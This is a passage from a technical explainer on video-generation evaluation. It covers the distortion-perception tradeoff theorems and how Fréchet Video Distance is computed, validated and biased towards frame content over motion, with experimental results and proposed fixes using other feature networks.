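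No method can achieve a better tradeoff between error and realism than these guesses. The guess is independent of the truth, and the truth averages to zero, so the expected error is 1 plus the average square of the guess. Guessing +1 or -1 raises that average, and any other guess is recognizably fake because the truth is always +1 or -1. With total variation as the measure of realism, the limit is a straight line, $P(D)=2-D$ for errors between 1 and 2, so each gain in realism raises the error by the same amount.

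### Why changing the distance doesn't remove the conflict

The number 0 scores best under squared error because it is an average, but a distance that doesn't reward averages isn't necessarily enough. One such distance counts every wrong answer as equally wrong, so the best strategy is to pick the most likely original, which is always a valid image. Blau and Michaeli tried this on their noisy handwritten digits, where one picture in eleven was blank and each particular digit picture had a one in 59,400 chance of appearing. As the noise increased, the method returned more and more blanks, because a blank was far more likely than any particular digit picture. Every output was a possible original, but far too many were blank.

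Their Theorem 1 extends this to any distance that has a single best method. Such a distance may give realistic outputs for one mix of images, but after an arbitrarily small change in the mix, the collection of outputs may no longer match the collection of originals. The proof starts from the fact that the best answer to an input depends only on which originals could have produced it, not on how common that input is. If the mix of inputs changes, the best answers stay the same, while the collections of originals and outputs both shift. The two collections can stay equal through every such change only if the method's answers to each input vary exactly as the possible originals do, which means choosing at random among several answers. But a random choice minimises the average distance only when all those answers are equally good, and then there is more than one best method, which contradicts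 the assumption.

By Theorem 2, if several methods tie for the lowest distortion, at least one of them is unrealistic, so minimising the distance can't guarantee a realistic result. In the example with +1 and -1, counting all wrong answers equally gives a random choice the same score as always guessing +1. Ties can easily arise with network features because the layers discard information, so different images can have the same features.

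Theorem 3 states the trade-off formally: $P(D)$ never rises as the permitted distortion increases. Raising the limit only adds methods to choose from, so the best available realism can't get worse. The proof uses no property of the distance, and Blau and Michaeli explicitly include squared differences between VGG features as a distortion measure. *Flow Map Denoisers* (Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra, 2026) likewise lists LPIPS as one.

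For most measures of the difference between distributions, the curve is also convex, so it falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Making an already very accurate method slightly more accurate can therefore make its output much less realistic.

LPIPS also has an averaging problem. It sums squared differences between weighted features, so averaging affects those features as it affects pixels under squared error. When several futures are possible, the frame with the lowest expected LPIPS is the one whose features are closest to the average features of those futures. That frame may not look blurred, because LPIPS compares more than pixel values, but it may not be a possible future either.

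### How much accuracy realism costs

By Blau and Michaeli's Theorem 4, perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest possible squared error, a loss of about 3 dB in PSNR. This is because a perfect generator, which produces each future as often as it occurs, has exactly twice the lowest error. By the same calculation, its expected LPIPS is at most twice the lowest achievable value.

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact price for squared error when the Wasserstein-2 distance measures realism. This distance is based on the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. If $D^*$ is the lowest possible error and $P^*$ is the Wasserstein-2 distance between real images and the outputs of the most accurate method, the lowest error at realism level $P$ is

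$$D(P)=D^*+\big[\max(0,\,P^*-P)\big]^2$$

In the example, always guessing 0 gives $D^*=1$, and each real value is a distance of 1 from 0, so $P^*=1$. Perfect realism means $P=0$, so the formula gives $1+1^2=2$, which is twice $D^*$.

Giving the guesses the same spread as the originals often adds less error than drawing at random from the originals that fit the input. Suppose the original is a number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1, and the input is that number plus independent noise of the same variance. The most accurate guess is half the input, with a mean squared error of 0.5, but these guesses vary less than the originals do. Dividing the input by $\sqrt2$ instead of 2 gives them the right spread and raises the error to 0.586, about 17% more. Drawing at random raises it to 1.

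Freirich and colleagues show that the error doubles if the input reveals some parts of the original exactly and nothing about the rest. They think this is rare in image restoration, where a damaged picture usually gives partial clues about every part of the original. A text prompt is closer to the case where the error doubles, since "a dog running on a beach" doesn't specify whether a particular paw is raised in frame 40.

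They also prove that the best compromises are weighted averages of the outputs of the most accurate method and the best perfectly realistic method. In the example, an equal blend gives +0.5 or -0.5, with an error of 1.25. By the Wasserstein measure, this is halfway to realism. In the experiment with an ideal observer, it is no better than 0, because neither +0.5 nor -0.5 ever occurs in real data. The shape of the trade-off therefore depends on how one measures realism. *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2026) notes that using a distance between distributions to measure realism is a widely accepted modelling assumption that nobody has derived from first principles.

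Zilberstein and colleagues built a single restoration model with a setting that shifts its outputs from accurate and smooth towards sharp but less faithful. In a test with two separate clusters of possible answers, the model's answers at the most accurate setting fell in the empty space between the clusters. Turning the setting up recovered both clusters but increased the error. They proved that the model follows the best possible trade-off curve for one simple kind of bell-shaped distribution. They observed similar behaviour on photographs of faces and animals, but did not prove that it is optimal there.

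### How far the argument reaches

Blau and Michaeli wrote about restoration, but the proof of the trade-off doesn't require the input to be a damaged image. It also applies to a text-to-video model, where $Y$ is a caption and $X$ is the video that someone captioned. The trade-off depends on the input allowing more than one output. If only one original fits each input, a method can recover it exactly, and the outputs are both perfectly accurate and perfectly realistic. Some video tasks come close to this, so low distortion is a sensible goal for them.

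The theorems also concern averages over many inputs, so they don't imply that a particular video with a low LPIPS score looks fake, or that one with a high score looks real. Realism here is a property of the whole collection of videos, so it doesn't measure whether each video follows its prompt.

The theorems also do not predict how large the conflict will be in a given task. *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (2026) says that improving perceptual quality "may incur a degradation" in distortion. A curve that never rises can still be flat, as it is when absolute error replaces squared error in the example with +1 and -1. Every guess from -1 to +1 then has an average error of 1, and so does a random choice between the two real values. Realism does not increase the error in this case, but minimising the error still gives a method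 no reason to choose the realistic option over a constant guess of 0.

Many methods are also far enough from the limit to improve in both error and realism. On the noisy digits, Blau and Michaeli trained a restoration network with a combination of squared-error and adversarial losses. It matched the error of the method that picks the most likely original, and its outputs were much more realistic.

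They then compared 16 algorithms for enlarging photographs fourfold. They measured realism with NIQE, which scores how far a picture departs from the usual statistics of photographs and doesn't need the original. They measured distortion with six different distances, including SSIM and one based on VGG features. With every distance, no algorithm was both highly accurate and highly realistic, and among those that came closest to being both, the more accurate ones were less realistic. This pattern is what the theorem predicts, although results from 16 algorithms can't prove that the combination is impossible.

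The same comparison shows why full-reference metrics can seem reliable for years and then stop working. When algorithms are well short of the limit, those with a smaller distance to the original can also get higher ratings from people, but near the limit this relationship reverses. People rated SRGAN, an adversarially trained algorithm, very highly, but none of the full-reference metrics in the test matched their ratings. Blau and Michaeli recommended always reporting a full-reference metric together with one that needs no reference.

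The best argument for LPIPS and its successors is that they can ease the conflict. Blau and Michaeli found the trade-off less severe for distances that reflect what an image shows. This is useful when generative software rebuilds part of a real picture. *Perceptual Refinement of an End-to-End Video Streaming Pipeline via Generative AI Layers* recommends learned metrics such as LPIPS and DISTS for such video, because PSNR and SSIM heavily penalise reconstructions that look realistic but are slightly out of place. With DISTS, generated grass can score almost as well as the original, so a decoder loses little measured accuracy by inventing convincing blades.

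These distances reduce the conflict by ignoring differences that don't matter, but how far this can go depends on the task. For grass, a metric can ignore the position of each blade and still use the reference to check the colour, length and density. For "a dog running on a beach", it would have to ignore the breed, the light, the camera angle, the direction of the run and the timing of every step. A metric that ignored all of these would no longer penalise a good video of a terrier for not showing a labrador, but the only information it would use from the recording is that a dog is running on a beach, which is already in the prompt.

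## How does FVD compare collections of videos, and what did it improve?

A metric that compares a generated video with one recording has to ignore some differences between them, and for an open prompt it would have to ignore nearly all of them. FVD avoids this problem by comparing collections of videos instead of pairs.

Unterthiner and colleagues adapted FVD from FID (Fréchet inception distance), which scores collections of images. FID compares the statistics of the responses that Inception, a network that classifies photographs, gives to generated and real images. FVD replaces Inception with a network that takes in many frames at once, so the responses can depend on movement as well as appearance.

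### From clips to lists of numbers

An evaluator first takes clips of equal length from both collections, usually 16 frames each, and resizes the frames to 224 by 224 pixels. *WorldForge V2* (2026), which controls the camera path in generated video, spreads the 16 frames evenly over each video, including the first and last. *VPTwin* (2026), which predicts video of robot arms, instead uses overlapping 16-frame clips that start eight frames apart. The choice of frames affects which movements the score can reflect. In a ten-second video, 16 evenly spread frames are about two-thirds of a second apart, which is close enough to follow a dog along a beach but too far apart to follow its stride.

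Each clip then goes through I3D, a version of Inception whose filters cover several frames as well as a patch of the picture. I3D learned to recognise actions from Kinetics-400, a dataset of YouTube videos that mostly show people. Its last layer outputs a number, called a logit, for each of 400 actions, and a higher logit means a higher predicted probability. FVD uses all 400 logits, rather than just the most likely action, to describe the clip, on the assumption that clips with similar content and movement get similar logits.

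Unterthiner and colleagues also tried an earlier layer of I3D and a version trained on 600 actions. They chose the 400 logits because these were among the best at ranking deliberately corrupted videos by the amount of damage.

### From lists to a distance

The evaluator then summarises each collection with a mean and a covariance matrix. The mean, $\mu$, is the average of the collection's lists, so it also has 400 numbers. The covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, is a 400-by-400 table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number, and every other entry measures how much two of the numbers rise and fall together across clips.

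A mean and a covariance matrix define a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. FVD is the Fréchet distance between the Gaussian for the real clips ($r$) and the one for the generated clips ($g$):

$$\mathrm{FVD}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\,(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two average lists. It is large when the generated clips differ from the real ones in a consistent way, such as all being blurry.

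The second term compares how the clips vary around those averages. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, adds up the diagonal of a matrix, so $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r)$ and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g)$ are the total variances of the two collections. The square root is the matrix that gives $\Sigma_r\Sigma_g$ when multiplied by itself. If the covariance matrices are equal, this root is $\Sigma_r$ and the second term is zero. FVD is therefore zero when the means and covariances both match, and a lower score is better.

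The Fréchet distance is the smallest average squared distance that can be achieved by pairing every real clip with a generated one. PSNR also averages squared differences over pairs, but its pairs are fixed in advance, while the Fréchet distance allows any generated clip to be matched with any real one.

The best pairing is hard to find for real collections, but for two Gaussians the formula gives it directly. FVD therefore relies on the Gaussians describing the features well, which later researchers have questioned. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, note that the result is the square of the Wasserstein-2 distance between the Gaussians. Freirich and colleagues used the same distance to measure realism in their work on the conflict between accuracy and realism, so in their terms FVD measures realism and not distortion.

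### Different faults with the same score

The formula is easier to follow with one number per clip instead of 400. With means $m$ and standard deviations $s$, it becomes

$$(m_r-m_g)^2+(s_r-s_g)^2$$

Suppose the number describes how fast a dog runs, on a scale where real clips have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Generator | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs too fast on average | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
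| Speeds too alike | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Speeds too varied | 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| A little too fast and too alike | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.25 |

All four generators get the same score, although they need different repairs. A viewer could notice the second generator's fault only by watching many clips together, since every speed it produces is common in real footage.

When more than one number describes each clip, a generator can also get the relationship between the numbers wrong. Suppose a second number measures how much sand the dog kicks up, and in real clips it has a correlation of 0.8 with speed. A generator might match the mean and standard deviation of both numbers but make them unrelated, so that slow dogs kick up as much sand as fast ones. The distance is then 0.42, higher than for any generator in the table, while a score that compared only each number's mean and variance would be zero.

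Lee and Kim split the distance into separate directions in feature space and found both shifts and changes in spread in real data. They used FID's 2,048 image features to compare pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, with photographs from the COCO collection. The direction that contributed most accounted for 24% of the distance, and along it the generated pictures had shifted towards simple scenes with one subject. Along the next direction, which mixed brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor settings, the averages matched but the generated pictures had 0.56 times the variance of the photographs.

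This kind of shift can raise the Fréchet distance even when individual pictures improve. When Stable Diffusion used more refinement steps, its pictures scored higher on ImageReward, a model that predicts which images people will prefer. Their distance from COCO also increased, and about two-thirds of the increase came from a further shift towards simple scenes. A collection with a low Fréchet distance resembles the reference set but doesn't necessarily contain better pictures.

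### How the 2018 study tested FVD

Unterthiner and colleagues first tested FVD on corrupted videos from three datasets. Every version they tried detected the damage to some degree. They also tested a simple extension of FID that ran Inception on each frame separately and averaged the features over the video, but it was generally worse at detecting changes in frame order.

The comparison with human judgments used four kinds of prediction model, including SV2P and the adversarial model by Lee and colleagues, trained on clips of a robot arm pushing objects. Different settings and stages of training produced more than 3,000 models. Each model received two opening frames and generated the next 14. FVD compared the generated videos with 256 recordings that the models had not seen, while PSNR and SSIM used the best of 100 samples.

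Raters then compared videos from the sets of ten models. Within each set, the models' scores on one metric were either spread out or nearly tied. The table shows how often each metric agreed with the raters, and how often the first two raters agreed with each other.

| Ten models | FVD | SSIM | PSNR | Two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out on FVD | 71.9% | 61.8% | 54.1% | 83.3% |
| Spread out on SSIM | 58.4% | 51.2% | 37.0% | 69.9% |
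| Spread out on PSNR | 63.5% | 45.9% | 44.8% | 72.5% |
| Tied on FVD | – | 51.5% | 56.3% | 79.3% |
| Tied on SSIM | 74.9% | – | 21.4% | 77.8% |
| Tied on PSNR | 81.0% | 44.6% | – | 84.4% |

When each metric was tested on a different set of models, spread out by that metric's own scores, FVD agreed with raters 71.9% of the time, compared with 51.2% for SSIM and 44.8% for PSNR. FVD also did better than SSIM and PSNR within every set where it could be compared with them. Its best result was 81.0%, on models tied on PSNR, which is close to how often two people agreed with each other. On the models spread out by SSIM, however, the frame-by-frame version of FID did better than FVD, at 62.7% against 58.4%.

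Guessing would not necessarily score 50% in this table, because raters could also answer that two videos were indistinguishable. A related test counted such answers as disagreement with the metric. If the same rule applied here and raters called a fifth of the pairs indistinguishable, guessing would agree with them 40% of the time, and PSNR's 44.8% would be slightly better than chance. PSNR's 21.4% on models tied on SSIM is harder to explain this way, because guessing would score that low only if raters called more than half of the pairs indistinguishable. PSNR therefore probably tended to give the worse videos higher scores in that set.

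In the row for models tied on FVD, two raters gave the same answer 79.3% of the time, which suggests that people saw differences FVD missed. Some of that agreement may come from pairs that both raters called equal. SSIM and PSNR did little to capture the differences FVD missed.

The human study also didn't test variety. Raters saw one video from each of two models, so they couldn't tell whether a model kept producing the same thing. The percentages are therefore evidence only about faults visible in single videos. The claim that FVD responds to missing variety rests on how FVD is calculated.

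The choice of metric could easily change which model ranked higher. Unterthiner and colleagues compared FVD and PSNR on more than 20,000 models trained on several datasets and found almost no relation between the two rankings. The rank correlation was -0.007. Perfect agreement would give -1, because a good model has a low FVD and a high PSNR.

### How large a difference people can see

The researchers tested how large an FVD gap people notice by having raters make 1,800 comparisons between models with an FVD of 200 or 400 and models that scored worse by set amounts. Raters agreed with FVD about as often as chance would predict when the gap was below 50 points, and agreement rose quickly for larger gaps. The researchers concluded that a difference of 50 points or more usually corresponds to a visible difference in quality.

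That threshold applies to short robot-arm clips and the models of 2018. *Audio and Visual Quality Measurement Using Fréchet Distance* (Kilgour and Unterthiner, 2019) shows examples from the same kind of footage, in which the frames go from blurry to sharp as the score falls from about 2,000 to 150. The best model in the 2018 benchmark scored 116 on the robot videos and the worst scored 316, so 50 points was a quarter of the difference between them.

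An FVD point has no fixed meaning outside such a setting. The same four kinds of model scored 78 to 208 on clips of people performing simple actions, but 1,026 to 2,031 on the hardest set of StarCraft game videos at the higher of two resolutions. A difference of 50 points is almost two-thirds of the lowest score and about 2% of the highest.

The score also depends on which features are used. *WorldForge V2* computes FVD on 1,024 numbers from an earlier layer of I3D instead of the 400 logits, so its scores are on a different scale even though the formula and the name are the same.

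Even a faithful attempt to repeat an evaluation can change the result. In *LEGO*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026) generate first-person video from footage shot by an outside camera. They re-evaluated a rival model, EgoX, with their own code because the original evaluation code wasn't public. EgoX's published FVD on familiar scenes was 184, but the released version scored 198 in the rerun. LEGO scored 156, so its lead is about 29 or 42 points, depending on which EgoX score is used. Both leads are below the 50-point threshold from 2018, but we can't use that threshold to tell whether viewers would see the difference, because the videos, models and reference set have all changed.

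### What FVD gained over frame metrics

FVD's main improvement is that it doesn't penalise a generator for producing a valid future that differs from the reference. A perfect generator scores about 3 dB lower on PSNR than the blurred average, but its clips have the same statistics as real ones, so its FVD would be zero apart from sampling error. The blurred average would have a worse FVD because blurred clips have different features from real footage.

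FVD can also score videos that have no matching recording. *PlayGen2* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that simulates the game Doom. If the model starts with the complete map, the researchers can replay its camera path in the real game engine and compare the two videos frame by frame with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. If it starts with only a small area, it has to generate the rest of the map as the player explores. Those new areas don't exist in the real game, so the researchers report only FID and FVD, using a fixed pool of real game footage as the reference set.

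FVD can still take some account of a model's input without comparing paired videos. When a model continues a video, the evaluator can include the opening frames in the clips that I3D receives, so a continuation that jumps to another scene produces an unusual clip. Unterthiner and colleagues imitated this fault by switching from one real video to another after a few frames, and FVD detected it. This method can't check whether a video matches a text prompt, because the prompt isn't part of the clip.

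Motion can affect the FVD score because I3D processes the frames together. *Dancing Stick Figures* (2026), a dataset for training video generators, tests I3D's features directly by measuring how far a clip's features move when the clip is damaged. The features of two undamaged clips with the same prompt but different seeds were typically 24.2 apart.

| Change to the clip | Typical distance from the original |
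|---|---|
| First frame repeated throughout | 29.1 |
| First eight frames looped | 28.5 |
| Frames shuffled | 27.5 |
| Frames in reverse order | 9.3 |

Freezing, looping and shuffling changed the features more than a new seed did, while playing the clip backwards had much less effect. These changes were measured as distances between single clips, not as FVD scores. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* that FVD itself responds only weakly to some motion faults.

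FVD can also penalise a lack of variety. Kilgour and Unterthiner point out that adversarially trained generators may produce only one type of object or a few viewing angles, and that looking at a handful of samples may not reveal this. In the example with running speeds, a generator that always showed a dog at the average speed would have a standard deviation of 0 and a distance of 1, four times the distance of the generators in the table. PSNR and SSIM don't measure variety because they score each video separately.

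FVD penalizes a lack of variety across the whole collection. If an evaluator generates one video for each of 2,000 different prompts, the collection can be as varied as the reference set even if the model makes the same video every time a prompt is repeated. For example, FVD would not reveal that the prompt "a dog on a beach" produces the same labrador from every seed.

### FVD in 2026

Researchers still report FVD routinely. Lee and Kim call the Fréchet distance a de facto standard for evaluating generative models. In their survey of image-to-video generation, Wang and colleagues write that UCF-101, a collection of human action videos, remains one of the most widely used test sets, particularly for computing FVD.

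FVD is also used in work that has little to do with human actions. *ReactDrive* (2026) uses it to compare simulated driving videos with recorded ones, and *VPTwin* uses it for robot manipulation. *VGGA* (2026), which develops a compressed representation for video generators, computes FVD with 2,048 generated videos, following what it describes as common evaluation practice.

Recent papers often report FVD with other scores. Cho and colleagues list it beside PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and three VBench scores for flicker, smoothness and amount of movement. *VGGA* adds a measure of whether the scene's 3D geometry stays consistent between adjacent frames.

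## Why can FVD improve while the motion gets worse?

FVD can fall when a generator produces better frames but worse motion, because FVD's features represent a video's content better than its motion. Ge and colleagues call this content bias and trace it to the training of I3D, the network that supplies the features. I3D learned to classify human actions, and an object or background is often enough to identify the action. For example, "playing saxophone" is the only Kinetics-400 category with a saxophone in it, so a network can recognize it from the instrument while ignoring the musician's hands.

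Suppose a generated saxophonist's fingers pass through the keys. I3D may still give "playing saxophone" a high logit, which keeps the clip's features close to those of real saxophone videos. If the instrument is smeared, the logit is more likely to drop and FVD is more likely to rise.

People don't need movement to name most Kinetics actions either. In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) shuffled the frames of each video and showed them alternately on the left and right of the screen, which keeps every picture but removes any impression of movement. Viewers then chose the action from a list of 5 to 15 similar ones. The researchers classed only 32 of the 400 Kinetics actions as needing information about time. For example, viewers struggled to tell yawning from sneezing when the frames were shuffled, while a single picture is enough to recognise bowling. Accuracy generally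 had to fall by more than 40 percentage points for an action to count, so movement probably helps with more than 32 actions.

Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, tested which units in video networks respond to single frames and which respond to movement. They made pairs of videos that shared only their individual frames, by shuffling the order, and pairs that shared only their movement, by redrawing one video in two visual styles. A unit that responds alike to both videos in a shuffled pair must be responding to the frames. In its last layers, I3D had about the same share of movement units as a network with no filters across time. The I3D they tested has a different internal design from the one in FVD, but it was trained on the same dataset.

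### Adding flicker without changing frame quality

To measure the bias, Ge and colleagues needed videos with equally bad frames but different motion. They corrupted 2,048 real clips from each of six datasets in two ways. In the steady version, every frame of a clip gets the same corruption, such as a particular warp. In the flickering version, each frame gets a new random corruption of the same strength, so shapes wobble as the video plays. FID, computed on individual frames, differed by at most 1.1% between the two versions.

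The table shows how much higher FVD was for the flickering version, averaged over five strengths of corruption.

| Dataset | Motion blur | Warping |
|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics (people talking) | 3.6% | 51.3% |
| Something-Something (handling everyday objects) | 14.0% | 57.4% |
| Kinetics-400 | 15.9% | 76.1% |
| UCF-101 | 16.8% | 73.0% |
| Taichi-HD | 18.2% | 81.9% |
| Sky Time-lapse | 35.7% | 123.5% |

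FVD rose in every case, so it is sensitive to flicker. The increase was substantial with warping and very small only with motion blur. But a slight improvement in frame quality can cancel the penalty for flicker. In one demonstration, steadily warped videos had an FVD of 317.10. Ge and colleagues then made the warping slightly milder but different in every frame, which produced severe flicker, and FVD improved to 310.52. They expect most people to prefer the steadily warped videos.

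This design is closer to the errors generators make than the shuffled and interleaved frames that FVD detected in the 2018 study. According to *Dancing Stick Figures*, FVD responded only weakly and inconsistently when videos were played backwards, though some dance moves may look natural in either direction. It responded much more to which actions the videos showed. The median FVD was 47.8 between collections made from different lists of prompts and 26.4 between collections made from the same list with different seeds, close to the 24.6 between random halves.

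### Still videos that beat moving ones

*StyleGAN-V* (2021), by Skorokhodov, Tulyakov and Elhoseiny, warned that a good image generator could get a good FVD with degenerate motion. In its tests on Sky Time-lapse, real still images scored 166.8, better than two generators that do produce movement, MoCoGAN (206.6) and VideoGPT (222.7). On FaceForensics, the stills scored 342.5, much worse than the worst of the six generators, which scored 185.9.

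Those stills were real photographs, so their picture quality was perfect. Ge and colleagues also tested how far FVD could fall using only a generator's own frames. They generated 16,384 videos from each model and froze each one by repeating its first frame 16 times. They then gave every frozen video a weight, optimised the weights to make FVD as low as possible, and used them to draw a final set of 2,048 videos. Nothing in that set moves, so any improvement in FVD must come from the pictures.

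These are the results on Sky Time-lapse for four generators.

| Generator | Moving | Frozen | Frozen and selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGAN | 157.13 | 230.64 | 115.55 |
| TATS | 125.62 | 279.75 | 126.32 |
| PVDM | 59.95 | 182.77 | 94.87 |
| StyleGAN-V | 56.63 | 206.56 | 104.27 |

Removing all movement raised DIGAN's FVD by about 74 points, but choosing better pictures lowered it by 115, so its frozen cloud videos scored better than its moving ones. Ge and colleagues also ran the selection on moving videos. Among DIGAN's tai chi clips, those with the largest weights looked better than those with the smallest.

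Across ten combinations of generator and dataset, selection cut the FVD of frozen videos by 32% to 55%, but only for DIGAN on Sky Time-lapse did the selected frozen videos have a clearly lower FVD than the moving ones. For TATS on the same dataset, the two were roughly level. On UCF-101, DIGAN's selected frozen videos scored 715.96, against 562.36 for its moving videos. The comparison also favors the frozen videos, because they were selected while the moving videos were a random sample. When the researchers applied the same selection to DIGAN's moving sky videos, FVD fell to 54.39, less than half the score of the selected frozen videos.

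So a generator is unlikely to get the best FVD score without any motion. But developers often use FVD to choose between versions of a model, and a version with better pictures and worse movement can score better.

### Repetition in long videos

The bias is easier to see in longer videos, where viewers have time to notice repeated motion. StyleGAN-V controls movement with a series of numbers called motion codes. When its developers instead generated the codes with an LSTM, a network that produces a sequence one step at a time, the motion collapsed into repeated patterns. On 128-frame sky videos, the collapsed version still had a lower, and therefore better, FVD than the normal model: 196.1 or 165.8, depending on the spacing of the codes, against 197.0. On FaceForensics, the normal model had the best FVD.

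Ge and colleagues retrained the LSTM version and got the same reversal on the sky videos, with an FVD of 172.71 for the collapsed motion and 190.82 for the normal model. Over 16 frames the order was correct, with 136.65 for the collapsed motion and 120.11 for the normal model. I3D was trained on 64-frame clips and can process longer ones because it averages its responses over the whole video. That average probably carries little information about whether the second half of a video repeats the first.

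Their other case concerns DIGAN, which was trained on 16-frame clips but can generate longer videos. *Long Video Generation with Time-Agnostic VQGAN and Time-Sensitive Transformer* (2022), an earlier paper with Ge as first author, found that these longer videos develop a repeating diagonal pattern. The first 16 frames, which look natural, had an FVD of 155.58. Frames 128 to 144, where the pattern is obvious, scored better, at 141.82. Here each measurement covers only 16 frames, so the length of the video can't explain the error. In both cases, FVD was already known to contradict what viewers saw, so these examples show that such reversals happen but not how often.

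*Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (Brooks, Hellsten and colleagues, 2022) introduces a generator designed to keep adding new scenery and compares it with StyleGAN-V. In StyleGAN-V's videos, clouds drift back and forth and a horse never gets past the obstacle in front of it. For each of four datasets, ten people judged each of 50 pairs of videos and chose the one with more realistic motion. They chose the new model's video over 80% of the time on every dataset.

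| Dataset | StyleGAN-V, FVD | New model, FVD |
|---|---|---|
| Horse riding | 196.2 | 95.9 |
| Mountain biking | 224.6 | 113.7 |
| Sky Time-lapse | 151.2 | 152.7 |
| ACID (drone footage of nature) | 112.4 | 166.6 |

FVD over 128 frames matched the viewers' preferences on riding and biking. The two models' scores were nearly tied on the sky videos, and StyleGAN-V scored much better on the drone footage. Brooks and colleagues think StyleGAN-V had better individual frames there, and perhaps better small movements, and they describe FVD as "essentially blind to unrealistic repetition of content over time". The viewers judged only motion, while FVD also covers picture quality, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But someone using FVD to choose the model with better motion would have picked the wrong one for drone footage.

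A much cruder measurement did detect the repetition. Brooks and colleagues compared the mix of colours in a video's first frame with the mix in later frames. In real videos, the two mixes gradually drift apart. They drifted apart too slowly in StyleGAN-V's videos, and too quickly in those from TATS and another generator, MoCoGAN-HD.

### Changing the feature network

If the bias comes from I3D's features, using different features should reduce it, even with the rest of the calculation unchanged. Ge and colleagues tried VideoMAE, a self-supervised network, meaning that it learns from the video itself rather than from labels. It is trained to fill in hidden patches of a video, and recognising one telltale object isn't enough to do that.

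They used three forms of VideoMAE-v2. One was trained only to fill in patches. The other two were trained further to name actions, one on Kinetics-710, a larger relative of Kinetics-400, and the other on Something-Something, where scenes look alike and the actions differ mainly in fine movement. The table shows the results of repeating the flicker test on UCF-101 with these and several other networks.

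| Feature network | Training | Motion blur | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | Action names, Kinetics-400 | 16.8% | 73.0% |
| TimeSformer | Action names, Kinetics-400 | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| TimeSformer | Action names, Something-Something | 7.9% | 52.4% |
| VideoMAE-v1 | Self-supervised, Kinetics-400 | 76.2% | 150.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | Self-supervised only | 113.8% | 640.6% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | Then action names, Kinetics-710 | 21.9% | 92.5% |
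| VideoMAE-v2 | Then action names, Something-Something | 213.4% | 435.0% |

The most informative comparison is between VideoMAE-v1 and the TimeSformer trained on Kinetics-400. They are the same size and were trained on the same dataset, but TimeSformer learned only from action names. Flicker raised the blur score by 76.2% with VideoMAE-v1 and 3.5% with TimeSformer. Ge and colleagues conclude that self-supervised training contributes the most to reducing the bias. The TimeSformer trained on Something-Something shows that labels that depend on movement weren't enough by themselves.

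The network's later training also matters a great deal. After further training on Kinetics action labels, VideoMAE-v2 was only slightly more sensitive to blurred flicker than I3D. Its features could even give frozen videos a better score than moving ones. Before any selection, DIGAN's frozen UCF-101 videos scored 357.61 and its moving ones 358.80, where lower is better. The purely self-supervised version also favored frozen videos on TATS's tai chi videos, with scores of 4.63 for the frozen ones and 5.88 for the moving ones. In both cases, I3D ranked the moving videos first by a wide margin.

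Only the form further trained on Something-Something did well throughout. It scored moving videos better than frozen ones in all ten combinations, and selection lowered the frozen scores by only 5% to 13%. DIGAN's sky videos scored 174.79 when moving, 408.17 when frozen, and 362.84 when frozen and selected. This form also corrected the rankings in both long-video cases. StyleGAN-V scored 332.80 and the collapsed version 616.74, while DIGAN's score rose from 133.37 in the first 16 frames to 150.61 in the later ones.

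A high percentage increase in the flicker test can also come from a weak response to bad frames, so it isn't necessarily a good result. The self-supervised form of FVD gave steadily warped UCF-101 clips a score of 7.95 and flickering ones 58.89. The percentage increase is large partly because 7.95 is small, and features that barely responded to damaged frames would have their own bias.

Some researchers have adopted the change. *Improving Video Diffusion Transformer Training by Multi-Feature Fusion and Alignment* (2025) reports "content-debiased FVD", computed with VideoMAE features on one random 16-frame clip from each video. The three forms behave so differently that a reader needs to know which one produced a score. Long videos remain difficult to evaluate this way because the computation VideoMAE needs grows with the square of the number of patches it processes.

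VideoMAE features can also miss obviously wrong motion. Allen and colleagues had a model continue 2,364 real videos and measured the distance in feature space between each generated continuation and the real one. One continuation moved the wrong way, yet its distance was the 38th smallest with I3D features and the 74th smallest with VideoMAE. It ranked 1,655th with features computed from the paths of tracked points. This is one example and compares pairs of videos, so it doesn't measure how FVD would behave over a whole collection.

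### Which directions make up the distance

The flicker test compares two total scores, and the result depends on how strong the corruption is. Lee and Kim repeated the test with I3D and motion blur. The flickering set's FVD was 1.41 times the steady set's at the mildest strength but only 1.07 times at the harshest, where the damage to the frames was so large that the flicker added little. Lee and Kim also split the distance into directions in feature space, as they did for Stable Diffusion's images.

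For the two Gaussians that FVD uses, the best pairing of real and generated clips is a formula $T$ that takes the features $x$ of a real clip to a matching point $T(x)$ in the generated collection. The gap between the two points is an arrow with a length and a direction. The directional Fréchet distance is the average squared length of the part of the arrow that lies along a chosen direction $w$:

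$$\mathrm{FD}(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[\big(w\cdot(x-T(x))\big)^2\big]$$

If there are two features and the arrow is 3 units along the first and 4 along the second, its squared length is 25. The first direction contributes 9, a share of 0.36, and the second contributes 16, a share of 0.64. In the same way, with 400 features, the contributions of 400 perpendicular directions add up exactly to FVD.

Lee and Kim rebuilt the steady and flickering versions of 2,048 UCF-101 clips. To represent damage to appearance, they took the ten directions that account for most of the distance between the real clips and the steady version. To represent flicker, they took the ten that account for most of the distance between the steady and flickering versions. They found both sets of directions using four of the five strengths of corruption. At the remaining strength, the middle one, they measured how much of the distance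 from the real clips to the flickering version lay along each set.

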